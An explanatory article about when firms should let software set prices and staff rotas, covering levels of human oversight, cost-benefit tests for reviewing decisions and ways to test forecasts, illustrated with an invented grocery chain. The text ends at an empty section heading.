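# When to let an algorithm set prices and staffing, and who answers for its decisions

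## What the algorithm decides and what a human in the loop can do

Automated pricing and scheduling systems forecast demand and use the forecast to set prices or draw up staff rotas. Supermarkets use them to mark down food close to its expiry date, hotels and landlords to set room rates and rents, and delivery platforms to decide which courier gets which order and at what pay. Software that assigns, schedules, monitors, evaluates, pays or disciplines workers is called algorithmic management. Some of these systems only make suggestions to a manager, while others change the price on the shelf or send the rota to workers' phones without anyone looking at the individual decision.

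A human in the loop is a person who must act, or has the chance to act, before an automated decision takes effect. How much that person can do depends on when they come in and what happens if they do nothing.

In this fictional example, a grocery chain has 50 stores. Each week, its software proposes 30,000 price changes and fills 5,000 shifts, or 600 price changes and 100 shifts per store.

### One price and one shift

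For a jar of pasta sauce in one of the invented chain's stores, the process starts with records of how many jars the store sold each day, at what price, and whether a promotion or a holiday increased sales. When the shelf was empty, the till recorded no sales even if customers wanted the sauce, so the forecast will be too low unless somebody corrects for this.

A forecasting model uses the records to estimate how many jars the store will sell next week at each price it might charge. Each jar costs the chain €1.20, so the rest of the table can be calculated from these estimates.

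| Price | Forecast sales | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2.00 | 110 jars | €220 | €88 |
| €2.50 | 90 jars | €225 | €117 |
| €3.00 | 70 jars | €210 | €126 |

The second column is the forecast. To choose a price from it, the chain also needs an objective, which states what it wants more or less of, and an optimiser, a program that searches the permitted choices for the one that scores best on the objective. The optimiser picks €3.00 if the chain wants to maximise gross margin, €2.50 if it wants to maximise revenue and €2.00 if it wants to sell as many jars as possible. With *p* for the price, *c* for the unit cost and *D(p)* for forecast sales at that price, these objectives are to maximise (*p* − *c*) × *D(p)*, *p* × *D(p)* and *D(p)* respectively.

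So one forecast yields three different prices, and a more accurate forecast would not settle which of them the chain should want, because that depends on what the firm is trying to achieve. Somebody at the firm has to choose that objective or accept the vendor's default, perhaps without noticing.

Separating the forecast from the objective also helps when a price turns out badly. If the store charges €3.00 and sells 40 jars instead of the predicted 70, the forecast was wrong, and the remedy is a better model or better data. If it sells 70 but regular customers resent the increase and start shopping elsewhere, the forecast was right, but the objective left out something the chain cares about, and retraining the model will not add it.

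Before a price reaches the shelf, it must pass the guardrails, which are fixed limits that the system may not cross, such as a price ceiling. Say the sauce sells for €2.50 today and the invented chain forbids any rise of more than 10% in a week. The ceiling is then €2.75, which rules out €3.00. Of the two prices left in the table, €2.50 has the higher margin, so the price stays the same. The chain gives up €9 of forecast margin in that store to spare customers a 20% rise within a week. Guardrails work without human supervision, which is a large part of their appeal at 30,000 price changes a week, but they stop only the errors that somebody anticipated.

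In the last step, execution, the software writes the price to the shelf label, the till and the website. Sales at that price then become part of the records the model uses for its next forecast.

Algorithms can be used for both dynamic and personalised pricing. Dynamic pricing changes a price with market conditions such as demand, stock or time of day. Personalised pricing uses a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. Critics and the drafters of several laws call it surveillance pricing.

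Staffing a shift follows the same steps. For Saturday between five and six in the evening, the model forecasts 120 customers from past till transactions. One cashier can serve 30 an hour, so four could just keep up if customers arrived evenly. Because they arrive unevenly, a queue will form. A fifth cashier would shorten it but cost another hour's wages. Whether that is worth it depends on how the chain's objective weighs a minute of a customer's waiting against a euro of pay. If the objective gives waiting no weight, the optimiser will schedule too few cashiers even when the forecast is good.

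The optimiser then assigns staff to shifts based on their contracted hours, their availability and the work they can do. It follows guardrails such as a minimum notice for shifts or a minimum rest between a late finish and an early start. Execution means sending the rota to the staff.

A manager overrides the algorithm when she changes or rejects what it proposed. She can override the price of a sauce and leave most of the store's other prices as they were, but overriding one shift can force her to override several more. If she takes a worker off Saturday evening, somebody else has to cover, and that person may then have too little rest to open the store on Sunday. She therefore needs to see the whole rota to judge a single shift.

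People can shape an algorithm's decisions in advance by choosing its data, objective and guardrails. These choices affect every price and shift it sets, whereas an override normally changes a single price or shift.

### Four levels of delegation

The level of delegation is how much the system does on its own. Four levels cover most of what firms do when setting prices and shifts. The examples below come from the invented chain.

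| Level | A price | A shift | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | The software suggests a price for the sauce; the manager enters whatever price she thinks right | The software suggests how many cashiers each hour needs; the manager writes the rota | The old price stays; there is no rota |
| Act after approval | The software changes the shelf labels once the pricing manager approves the list | The software sends out the rota once the store manager approves it | The old price stays; no rota goes out |
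| Act unless vetoed | The software posts its list at noon and changes the labels at six, except for items that somebody has struck out | The software posts a draft rota on Monday and sends it out on Wednesday unless the store manager objects | The new price takes effect; the rota goes out |
| Act and report | The software changes the label and enters the change in a daily report | A worker calls in sick; the software gives the shift to a colleague who has signed up for extra hours, then tells the manager | The new price is already on the shelf; the colleague already has the shift |

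The last column matters most. A manager with a right of approval and a manager with a right of veto may have the same information and the same power to refuse, but a proposal takes effect without a response only under the veto. Managers commonly fail to respond when the volume is high. If one person at the invented chain had to approve all 30,000 price changes in a 40-hour week, she would have less than five seconds for each, so she would approve them in bulk or let old prices stand. Even with more time, she might approve bad proposals, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

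By the definition above, "act and report" has no human in the loop. The manager can reverse a price later, but some customers will already have paid it.

A firm can choose different levels of human oversight for different decisions. The invented chain could let its software cut the price of bread in the last hour before closing and simply report the change, but require a person's approval before it raises the price of infant formula by even a cent. The choice depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do, and to whom.

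Scales of this kind come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The best-known one comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. An operator at the surface may have to work through murky water and a delayed signal, so it helps to let a computer on the vehicle carry out short stretches of the task while the operator sets the goals, watches and takes over when necessary. Engineers call this supervisory control. The report's scale has ten levels, from the person doing the whole job to the computer doing it and deciding whether to tell anyone. The four levels in the table correspond roughly to levels four to seven of the report's scale.

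The scale describes what authority a person has but not whether she can use it, and in that respect it is a loose fit for shops. Someone guiding a mechanical arm attends to one task at a time and can see it going wrong. A pricing manager faces thousands of small decisions at once, and the harm from a bad one may not appear on any screen she looks at.

Two decades later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a second refinement in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They separated four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For the pasta sauce, these are roughly the sales records, the forecast, the optimiser and the shelf label.

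A firm's pricing has no single level of automation, because each part of the process can be automated separately. A firm can automate its forecast completely and still have a manager choose every price. It can also let software update the price labels after the manager chooses, which saves staff a lot of manual work without taking away anyone's judgment. The levels in the table mostly describe how decisions are selected and carried out. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a manager who used to write rotas now checks them, which takes different skills.

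### How common these systems are

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about their firms' use of algorithmic management, and released a working paper on the survey in February 2025. It describes the survey as the first of employers to give representative figures on the subject across several countries. According to the OECD's summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

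These rates are high, which the OECD itself attributes to its broad definition. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines the term as software, with or without AI, that fully or partly automates tasks that human managers traditionally did. The survey listed 15 uses, from allocating schedules and tracking location to setting targets and keeping a performance leaderboard, and a firm counted if it had just one. Software that only collects data on workers is also included, so a digital time clock would seem to qualify. The survey therefore doesn't show that nine in ten American firms let software schedule their staff.

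OECD figures show that 76% of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had between three and five. In the four European countries, 69% of managers reported tools that instruct workers, which include scheduling tools, and 35% reported tools that evaluate them. Firms were also warier of using software to punish workers than to reward them. Across all six countries, 14% had a tool for sanctioning poor performance and 23% had one for rewarding good performance.

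A newer survey gives a lower figure. On 14 October 2026 the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies (mid-caps are somewhat larger than small businesses). According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to, though most users are still at a limited and experimental stage. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* adds that 36% of users apply the tools to monitoring performance and 30% to logistics, planning and staff scheduling. That 30% is about one in eight of all the companies surveyed.

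The two surveys asked different people about different things, so the drop from 79% to 42% doesn't show that European firms are giving these tools up. The Eurobarometer left out large companies, so it is probably the better guide for a small or medium-sized European business. None of the 15 tools in the OECD survey sets prices, and the press accounts of the Eurobarometer give no figure for pricing.

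In the Eurobarometer, some 90% of companies said that people make the decisions. The figure for full automation is 2%, which EUbusiness and The Brussels Times both report as a share of decisions. *Eurobarometru*, from the Romanian news site Calea Europeană, instead reports it as the share of companies whose systems are fully automated. The Romanian reading seems likelier, since the 90% is also a share of companies.

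On either reading, "people decide" can describe very different levels of human control. A manager who uses a forecast to write the rota could give that answer, and so could one who approves 600 price changes with a single click. EUbusiness also reports that 49% of the companies do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff.

Managers who already use such tools are more positive but have reservations. In the OECD survey, 60% said the software had improved the quality of their decisions, though this is their own impression rather than a measured result. The same share reported a greater need for analytical skills such as interpreting data, while 3% reported less need, which is consistent with automation changing the manager's job. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about the tools' effect on workers. The most common concern, cited by 28%, was that it was unclear who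 was accountable when a decision turned out to be wrong.

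## Sorting decisions by what a mistake costs and who pays for it

Nobody can closely review 30,000 price changes a week, so the hypothetical grocery chain must choose which of its software's decisions a person should check. The choice depends on how much a mistake costs, whether anyone can undo it, how soon it shows, whether it affects many cases at once, whether a person has information the model lacks, and who bears the loss.

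### What makes a mistake serious

If the software prices a jar of sauce 20 cents too low and the store sells 90 jars, the invented chain loses at most €18. If it cancels a shift that the store needed, a cashier loses a day's pay. Limits such as the chain's 10% cap on weekly price rises reduce what one mistake can cost, so the chain can leave more decisions to the software.

Undoing a decision does not always undo its effects. A worker who gets her shift back the same evening may already have paid for childcare or turned down other work. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), a study of tennis matches in which technology can correct the umpire's line calls, therefore treats even a corrected error as harmful.

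A report after the fact is enough when errors show quickly. If the evening markdown on bread is too small, the store will have unsold loaves at closing time and can cut the price further the next day. But if prices are generally too high, regular customers may leave over several months while the weekly margin looks better. A manager who reads the daily report will see nothing wrong, and the software will repeat the mistake every week.

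Software also repeats a mistake across stores. A manager who misreads a supplier's cost list misprices goods in one store, but a pricing system that makes the same error can misprice them in all of a chain's 50 stores before they open.

A person's time is most useful where she knows something the model does not. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) uses a mathematical model to compare an algorithm's price with the same price capped by a manager. In the paper's example, the software recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, and the manager caps it at $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80. If the algorithm keeps improving as data accumulate and the manager's rule of thumb does not, the cap usually adds nothing. It can help when the algorithm ignores competitors, assumes the wrong relation between price and demand, or learns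 from faulty data. Chen explains in Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom* that software without competitors' prices sets prices as a monopolist would, and so tends to charge too much. These results come from simplified models rather than data from petrol stations, but they suggest asking managers what they know before asking them to check prices.

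The last criterion is who bears the loss from a mistake. A firm's accounts record its own losses but may never record the childcare bill of a worker whose shift it cancelled. A firm that judges its software only by its own results will therefore let it make too many of the decisions that hurt other people.

Governments already sort automated decisions in a similar way. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to federal agencies, not shops, has four impact levels. The effects are often reversible and brief at level I, and often irreversible and perpetual at level IV. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Proposed amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*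 (2024) kept that division but added that people should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system even at the lower levels. In the EU, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) also asks for more formal and robust oversight processes where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter ones where it is low.

Canadian agencies find their level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It adds up points for risk, to a maximum of 169, of which 52 are for the decision's impact on people, including its duration and reversibility. Because the points are added together, low scores on other questions can hide a severe harm. A system with all 52 impact points and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is level II, where software may decide alone, though that combination is unlikely in practice.

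In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) makes the same criticism of scores for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a good average can hide errors in the amounts. Lonkar proposes minimum requirements that good scores elsewhere cannot offset. A firm could likewise require a human decision whenever a mistake would do a person lasting harm, however well the system scores.

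### When it pays to review each case

A short calculation shows whether a person should review each of the remaining decisions. If the software gets a decision wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong decision costs *L*, the expected loss without review is *p* × *L*.

Each review costs *k*, mostly in the reviewer's time. If the decision was wrong, she fixes it with probability *c*, so an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* remains. If the decision was right, she may spoil it, with probability *f* and at a cost of *H*, which adds (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H*. Review pays when these three costs together come to less than the loss without review:

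*k* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H* < *p* × *L*

Subtracting *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* from both sides gives the test:

***p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H***

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the cost of the good decisions it spoils. If fixing an error leaves some harm behind, *L* should include only the harm that review can prevent.

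This reasoning is old. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected costs to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, counting the misses and false alarms of both. For factories, the statistician W. E. Deming proposed a tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything, as Baudin (2017) recounts. If a reviewer fixes every error and spoils no correct answers, the test simplifies to *p* > *k* / *L*, where *p* is the chance of an error, *k* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, so review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss from a faulty answer, but not when it costs 40%.

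The table applies the full test to two decisions at the invented grocery chain. All the figures are invented too.

| | Routine price change | Shift cancelled at a day's notice |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance that the software is wrong | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| *c*, chance that the reviewer fixes an error | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| *L*, cost of an error | €40 | €150 |
| *k*, cost of a review | €1 | €2 |
| *f*, chance of spoiling a good decision | 0.05 | 0.05 |
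| *H*, cost of spoiling it | €10 | €20 |
| Loss prevented, *p* × *c* × *L* | €0.40 | €9.00 |
| Cost of reviewing, *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H* | €1.49 | €2.90 |
| Review each one? | No | Yes |

Each reviewed price change loses the invented chain €1.09 on average, or about €32,700 a week for all 30,000 changes. If a reviewer's time costs €30 an hour, €1 pays for two minutes, so reviewing every change would take 1,000 hours a week.

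That answer applies to an average price change, but some changes are much riskier. With the other figures unchanged, review saves more than it costs once *p* exceeds about 7%. The chain might find prices this risky among new products or products whose pack size the supplier has just changed.

When reviewers have too little time for every case that passes the test, they should start with the cases where they expect a review to save the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that this ranking gives the lowest total cost for a given number of reviews, and that each further review saves no more than the one before. It also shows why one cut-off for the error rate may not be enough, because a mistake in one direction can cost more than a mistake in the other. If a wrong price rise costs the invented chain more than a wrong price cut, the chain should review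 rises at a lower risk of error than cuts.

For the cancelled shift, review costs €2.90 and prevents €9.00 of loss. Of the €150 total loss, the store bears €30, from longer queues and missed sales minus the wages it saved, and the worker bears €120, mainly in lost pay. If the chain counts only its own €30, the benefit of review falls to 0.10 × 0.6 × €30 = €1.80, which is less than the €2.90 it costs. A manager looking after the chain's profit would then stop reviewing cancellations, even though the error rate and the reviewer's skill haven't changed.

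Compensation can make the two answers agree. Review saves the chain money once a wrong cancellation costs the chain itself more than about €48, so having to pay the worker €20 for each mistake would be enough. But review doesn't help a worker whose shift the software correctly cancelled because the store was quiet. She loses her pay too, and only a guardrail or a different objective can protect her.

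The test also helps a firm choose between approval and veto. It should choose the level at which a manager's silence does less harm. Suppose the store manager looks at only half of the proposed cancellations. Under a veto, the average gain from review drops from €6.10 to €3.05 per cancellation. Under a right of approval, the workers whose cancellations she missed keep their shifts, and the store may pay for hours it doesn't need.

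### Where the calculation can mislead

The ranking proof in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* assumes that reviewing one case does not change the value of reviewing another. That assumption often fails for pricing errors. An error rate of 2% could mean that 600 of the invented chain's 30,000 prices are wrong every week, or that all of them are wrong in one week out of 50. The test result is the same in both cases, €0.40 against €1.49. But in the second case, the chain loses nothing for 49 weeks and €1.2 million (30,000 × €40) in the remaining week.

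The remedy is to review the list as a whole. Suppose a manager spends €100 worth of time each week comparing the number and average size of the price rises with those of earlier weeks. She would catch 90% of faulty lists and hold up 5% of good ones, at a cost of €5,000 per delay. The same inequality now gives 0.02 × 0.9 × €1.2 million = €21,600 against €100 + 0.98 × 0.05 × €5,000 = €345, so reviewing the list is well worth the money, even though checking each price is not.

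Brown and Rutemiller describe MIL-STD-105D, an American military standard for inspecting factory batches. Inspection becomes stricter when two of five consecutive batches fail and can return to normal after five consecutive passes. The invented chain could similarly require approval for its price lists after a bad week and restore "act and report" after several good ones.

Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. Five wrongly cancelled shifts can cost five workers a day's pay each, or one worker a week's pay, which she may need for rent. Multiplying the average loss by the number of errors treats these outcomes as equal.

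Firms also seldom know *p* and *c*. To estimate *p*, a firm has to compare the forecast with what happened, and to estimate *c*, it needs cases with known errors. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) suggests that asking the reviewers is a poor substitute. In the study, 1,156 people predicted whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default, in most cases after seeing a statistical model's prediction. Participants could not judge their own accuracy or the model's.

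In the release task, people working alone scored 0.750 on a scale where 1 is perfect, people who saw the model's prediction scored 0.774, and the model alone scored 0.803. Seeing the predictions helped people, but their changes to the predictions made the results worse on average, which is the harm that *f* and *H* stand for. The participants were members of the public working online, and experienced store managers may do better.

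Lonkar recommends recording whether a reviewer corrected an error, accepted one, changed something that was right or passed on a case she could not settle. If later checks show which decisions were right, this log can be used to estimate both *c* and *f*. Lonkar also points out that finding no errors does not prove there are none. If the invented chain checked 100 cancellations and all were right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

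Rough figures are often good enough. A reviewer who caught every wrong price would still prevent only €0.80 of loss per price change, less than the €1.49 that review costs. For cancelled shifts, review saves more than it costs even if the reviewer catches only one error in five. If plausible estimates lead to different answers, the firm should measure before it decides.

Review can also change how often people make the errors it is meant to correct. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* therefore compares a calculation that uses umpires' error rates without review with one that uses their error rates once review exists. At the invented chain, buyers who know a manager will check every price might enter costs less carefully, or more carefully because somebody will notice mistakes, and a trial would show which.

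### Whether a person is owed a hearing

Some people reject the calculation for decisions about a person, however good the figures are. Suppose the invented chain's software selected workers for dismissal and was right 99.9% of the time. Reviewing each case would prevent very little loss. On this view, the worker should still be able to put her side to someone who can change the outcome and must give her reasons. The chain owes her that as a person, even if the hearing changes nothing. The calculation omits this obligation, and it lets small savings for thousands of shoppers outweigh one worker's chance to speak. Green and Chen similarly write that fair procedure requires decisions to be correctable and ethical as well as accurate, and that algorithms adapt poorly to unusual circumstances.

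Defenders of the calculation can reply that hearings take time from other people and lose their value when there are too many. A ten-minute conversation about each of the invented chain's 5,000 weekly shifts would take more than 800 hours a week. Managers would hurry through them, and the hearings would become a formality. A hearing can also come after the decision if the firm can still put things right.

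The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned much like this in *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, when it decided whether the government had to hold a hearing before stopping a man's disability benefits. The court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error, the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the administrative burden. These correspond roughly to *L*, *p*, *c* and *k*. The court agreed with the government that the hearing could come later, and a claimant who won would receive full back payment. According to Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court also thought a hearing less valuable here than in welfare cases because disability decisions rely heavily on standardised medical documents.

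The case concerned public benefits and does not bind private employers, but it shows the limits of the reply. Back pay can make up for most of what a worker loses with a cancelled shift. It does much less for someone who has lost her job and then her home while waiting for a hearing, and in her situation the objection is stronger than the reply. A sensible compromise is to hold a hearing before dismissals and other decisions that cannot be put right later, to offer one on request after smaller decisions about a person, and to use the calculation for the rest. Some workers also have a legal right to human review, regardless of the employer's calculation.

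### Eight decisions and their levels

Some employers delegate more than these criteria support. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Rejecting applicants is poorly suited to full automation because mistakes are rarely discovered. The applicant seldom learns why she failed, and the firm never sees how well she would have worked. In the ICO's example of meaningful human involvement, a recruiter reads every candidate's scores and answers, can consult the CVs, and then decides.

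The table below sorts eight of the invented chain's decisions. Managers get a veto only where their failure to object can hurt no one but the chain.

| Decision | Cost of a mistake, and who pays | Can the chain undo it, and does it show? | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine price change within the guardrails | Small; mostly the chain | Easily undone; shows in sales within days | Act and report |
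| Weekly price list with far more or larger rises than usual | Very large; the chain and its customers | Hard to undo once customers have paid; shows at once in the totals | Act after approval, based on the totals |
| Clearance price for seasonal goods in one store | Moderate; the chain | Lost margin is gone; the manager may know of a local event that the model does not | Act unless vetoed |
| Price rise on infant formula | Possibly serious; parents with few alternatives | The price is easily undone, the hardship is not; may not show in sales | Act after approval |
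| Giving a sick colleague's shift to a volunteer | Small; the chain and the volunteer | Easily undone before the shift starts; shows the same day | Act and report |
| Cancelling a shift at a day's notice | €150 in the worked case; mostly the worker | Pay can be restored, other plans often cannot; shows the next day | Act after approval |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Possibly large; the applicant and the chain | Rarely undone; hardly ever shows | Recommend |
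| Dismissing a worker | Very large; the worker | Hard to undo; may show only if she appeals | Recommend, with a hearing before a manager decides |

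## Testing the forecast before launch and while it runs

The 2% error rate for price changes at the invented grocery chain was an assumption. Before the chain lets its software act on 30,000 prices a week, it needs to measure the actual rate and learn where the errors fall and whether they are too high or too low. It can test the software in stages, starting with old records, which puts no customer or worker at risk, and ending with real prices and rotas in a few stores.

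### Backtesting against a simple rule

In a backtest, a firm trains its model on older records and compares the forecasts with results from a later period left out of the training data. The invented chain might train on everything up to the end of June, forecast the first week of July and record the errors, then add that week to the training data and forecast the next. Repeating this over a full year of records covers Christmas, the school holidays and at least one heatwave.

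The test period has to come after the training period. If the chain held back random days instead, the model could use Friday and Sunday to fill in Saturday, which it can never do in real use. The backtest should also include only information that was available when the rota was due. If rotas go out two weeks ahead, including the day's actual weather makes the model look better than it is. If the chain tries 20 models and keeps the best, that model's score will be partly luck, so the chain should test it again on months it didn't use to make the choice.

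An error figure, or a vendor's claim of "88% accuracy", means little without a baseline to compare it with. A simple baseline for customer numbers is the count from till receipts for the same hour in the previous week. Suppose the invented chain's model misses by 14 customers an hour on average and the baseline misses by 16. The model has reduced the error by an eighth, which may or may not justify the vendor's fee.

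The chain should then break the errors down by store and hour, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. At weekday lunchtimes, the forecast might be 20 customers too low in a city-centre store and 20 too high in a suburban one. The average error, or bias, across the two is zero, but the city-centre store is two-thirds of a cashier short every weekday lunchtime, and the same people face the queue each time.

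With 50 stores open 90 hours a week, the chain has 4,500 combinations of store and hour to check, and the forecast will look biased for some of them just by chance. A bias that shows up in both halves of the test year is more likely to be real.

### Checking the range and staffing to it

A forecast of 120 customers is more useful with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual outcome a stated share of the time. A retailer can test its intervals by counting how often they do. Over 200 store-days at a hypothetical chain, 90% intervals should contain the actual number of customers about 180 times. If they contain it only 164 times, or 82%, the intervals are probably too narrow.

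If the days are independent, the standard deviation of that count is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 4.2. The result is 16 below the expected number, or 3.8 standard deviations. A gap that large is very unlikely to be bad luck, so the intervals are too narrow.

But store-days are seldom independent, because a snowstorm or a bank holiday affects many stores at once. Suppose the 200 store-days come from ten stores over 20 days, and the misses of any two stores on the same day have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the standard deviation rises to 8.2. The shortfall is then about two standard deviations, which justifies collecting more days of data but not rejecting the model.

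The chain should also check the width of the intervals, since a range from zero to 1,000 customers would pass every coverage test. It should count misses above the range separately from misses below it. If 30 of the 36 misses were days with more customers than the top of the range, the model is underestimating busy days in particular.

The range matters because the best number of staff is usually not the average forecast. Suppose a Saturday evening in one of the invented stores needs 20 staff-hours on average, with a standard deviation of 4 and a normal distribution. Each hour the store is short costs €45 in lost sales, waiting and strain on the staff, and each idle hour costs €15. If *F(q)* is the probability that the evening needs no more than *q* hours, one more hour saves (1 − *F(q)*) × €45 on average and wastes *F(q)* × €15. The store should add hours until the two are equal:

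***F(q)* = 45 / (45 + 15) = 0.75**

Staffing to the 75th percentile means scheduling 20 + 0.674 × 4 = 22.7 hours. This costs about €76 an evening in shortages and idle time, compared with about €96 for staffing to the average.

The answer depends on what the store includes in the €45. If it counts only €15 of lost sales, the formula gives 0.5, and the plan falls to 20 hours.

It also depends on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the true standard deviation is 6 instead of 4, the 75th percentile is 24.0 hours, and 22.7 hours will be enough on only 67% of evenings. A check of average errors would not reveal this problem, because the average forecast is still right. A coverage test would, because the supposed 90% interval would contain the outcome on only about 73% of evenings.

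### From a silent trial to a few stores

Next, the invented chain runs the software on live data for a few weeks without letting it act. The software saves its proposed prices and rotas to a file, and managers carry on as before, preferably without seeing the proposals, so that the proposals don't influence them. This trial reveals practical faults that a backtest misses, such as a sales feed that arrives after the forecast has run. It also tests rotas well, because the chain can compare the proposed number of cashiers with the number of customers who came.

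A silent trial cannot test most of the prices. If the software proposed €2.75 for the pasta sauce and the store charged €2.50, nobody knows how many jars would have sold at €2.75. Only a launch can show that, and it should be limited to some stores, with similar stores left unchanged for comparison.

Suppose the invented chain picks ten stores at random for the launch and ten others for comparison. Average weekly margin rises from €100,000 to €104,000 in the launch stores and from €98,000 to €101,000 in the others. The software's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, €1,000 per store a week. A before-and-after comparison of the launch stores alone would put it at €4,000.

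Even the €1,000 gain may be due to chance. If the change in margin varies between stores with a standard deviation of €2,000, the standard error of the difference is €2,000 × √(2/10), or about €890, which is only slightly smaller than the estimate. The chain would need more stores or more weeks before it could claim a gain, and longer still to see whether regular customers were gradually leaving.

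The comparison fails if the two groups of stores share customers. When a launch store raises its prices and shoppers go to a nearby comparison store instead, the comparison store's extra sales make the launch store look worse than it is. The chain should also record results that the algorithm's objective leaves out, such as complaints, queue times and late changes to shifts.

### Errors that a good accuracy score hides

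A model can pass a backtest and still set bad prices if the test data have the same fault as the training data, or if the firm is about to change the pattern the model has learned.

Sales records don't include what customers would have bought after a product sold out, so a forecast that is too low can look accurate. If a store's customers want 20 loaves a day but it receives only 15, a model that forecasts 15 has no measured error, the store orders 15 again, and the shortage never appears in the data. Leaving out the days when bread sold out makes the problem worse, because those are the busiest days. It is better to record when the shelf emptied and estimate the missing sales from how fast the bread was selling until then.

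More data will not correct faults like this. Chen and colleagues analysed faulty records, including records of capped sales filled in with estimates. If one record in ten is 30 units too high, the forecast settles 3 units too high however many records the firm collects.

A manager's cap on the forecast can help even if it is slightly wrong. If true demand never exceeds 100, the result implies that a cap of 97 or more does no harm and a cap of 103 or more has no effect.

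A model can also learn the wrong effect of price if managers raised past prices because demand was high. If one of the invented stores sells 100 tubs of ice cream at €4 on hot days and 60 tubs at €3 on cool ones, a model trained only on prices and sales will predict that a higher price sells more ice cream. Its forecasts will be accurate as long as managers keep pricing that way. Then the optimiser sets a price of €4 on a cool day, and the store sells 45 tubs instead of the 100 forecast.

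Adding the temperature to the model fixes this example, but managers also respond to things nobody records, such as a street festival. It is more reliable to vary some prices for reasons unrelated to demand, ideally at random. Shoppers may object, and Chen and colleagues note that firms that fear a backlash usually experiment through promotions such as $10-off coupons.

Competitors' prices cause a similar error when they are missing from the data. Chen and colleagues give the mathematics for two similar firms. A firm's sales are α − β*p* + γ*p′*, where *p* is its own price, *p′* is its rival's, and β is larger than γ. The algorithm doesn't know about the rival and fits a straight line to the firm's own prices and sales. With plenty of data, the price it recommends approaches

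**[α + γμ(1 − ρ)] / [2(β − γρ)]**

where μ is the average past price of both firms and ρ is the correlation between their prices. The trouble comes from ρ. If the rival has usually raised its price at the same time, the firm has rarely lost customers to it, and the data make shoppers look less sensitive to price than they are.

With invented figures of α = 120, β = 20, γ = 10 and an average price of €4.00, the firm loses 20 sales if it alone raises its price by €1. If the correlation between the two firms' prices is 0.5, the algorithm estimates a loss of 15 sales and recommends €4.67. If the two prices have always moved together, it estimates a loss of 10 and recommends €6.00, the price the two firms would charge if they colluded. When the rival charges €4.00, the firm's revenue is €320 at €4.00, €311 at €4.67 and €240 at €6.00.

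The proposed remedy is to match the rival's price whenever it is lower. That works unless the rival's price is very low. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, matching a price below €2.67 would bring in less revenue than staying at €4.67. The proof assumes straight-line demand and ignores costs, so a shop can rely on it for the direction of the error but not its size.

More data also cannot fix a demand curve with the wrong shape. In one of the paper's examples, the true curve bends and the most profitable price is 4, but the algorithm fits a straight line. By the paper's formula, that line leads to a price of about 5.05 and roughly 5% less profit. The paper's safeguard keeps the algorithm's price near whichever price earned most in past trials, here between 4 and 6. Because 5.05 is within that range, the safeguard would not change it. The safeguard helps only when the algorithm's price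 is further off.

Finally, the forecast can be right while other inputs are wrong. If new age checks at the invented chain have cut the number of customers a cashier can serve from 30 an hour to 24, and the software still uses the old figure, the rotas will include too few cashiers. Testing the customer forecast won't reveal this, or that a worker listed as available on Sundays no longer is. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, a study of Los Angeles, cites a working paper by Kwon, Moreno and Raman (2025) on inaccurate inputs to scheduling software. The chain can check its inputs at little cost by drawing 50 entries at random each month and asking the workers and store managers concerned whether each is still correct.

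### Watching for drift and deciding when to stop

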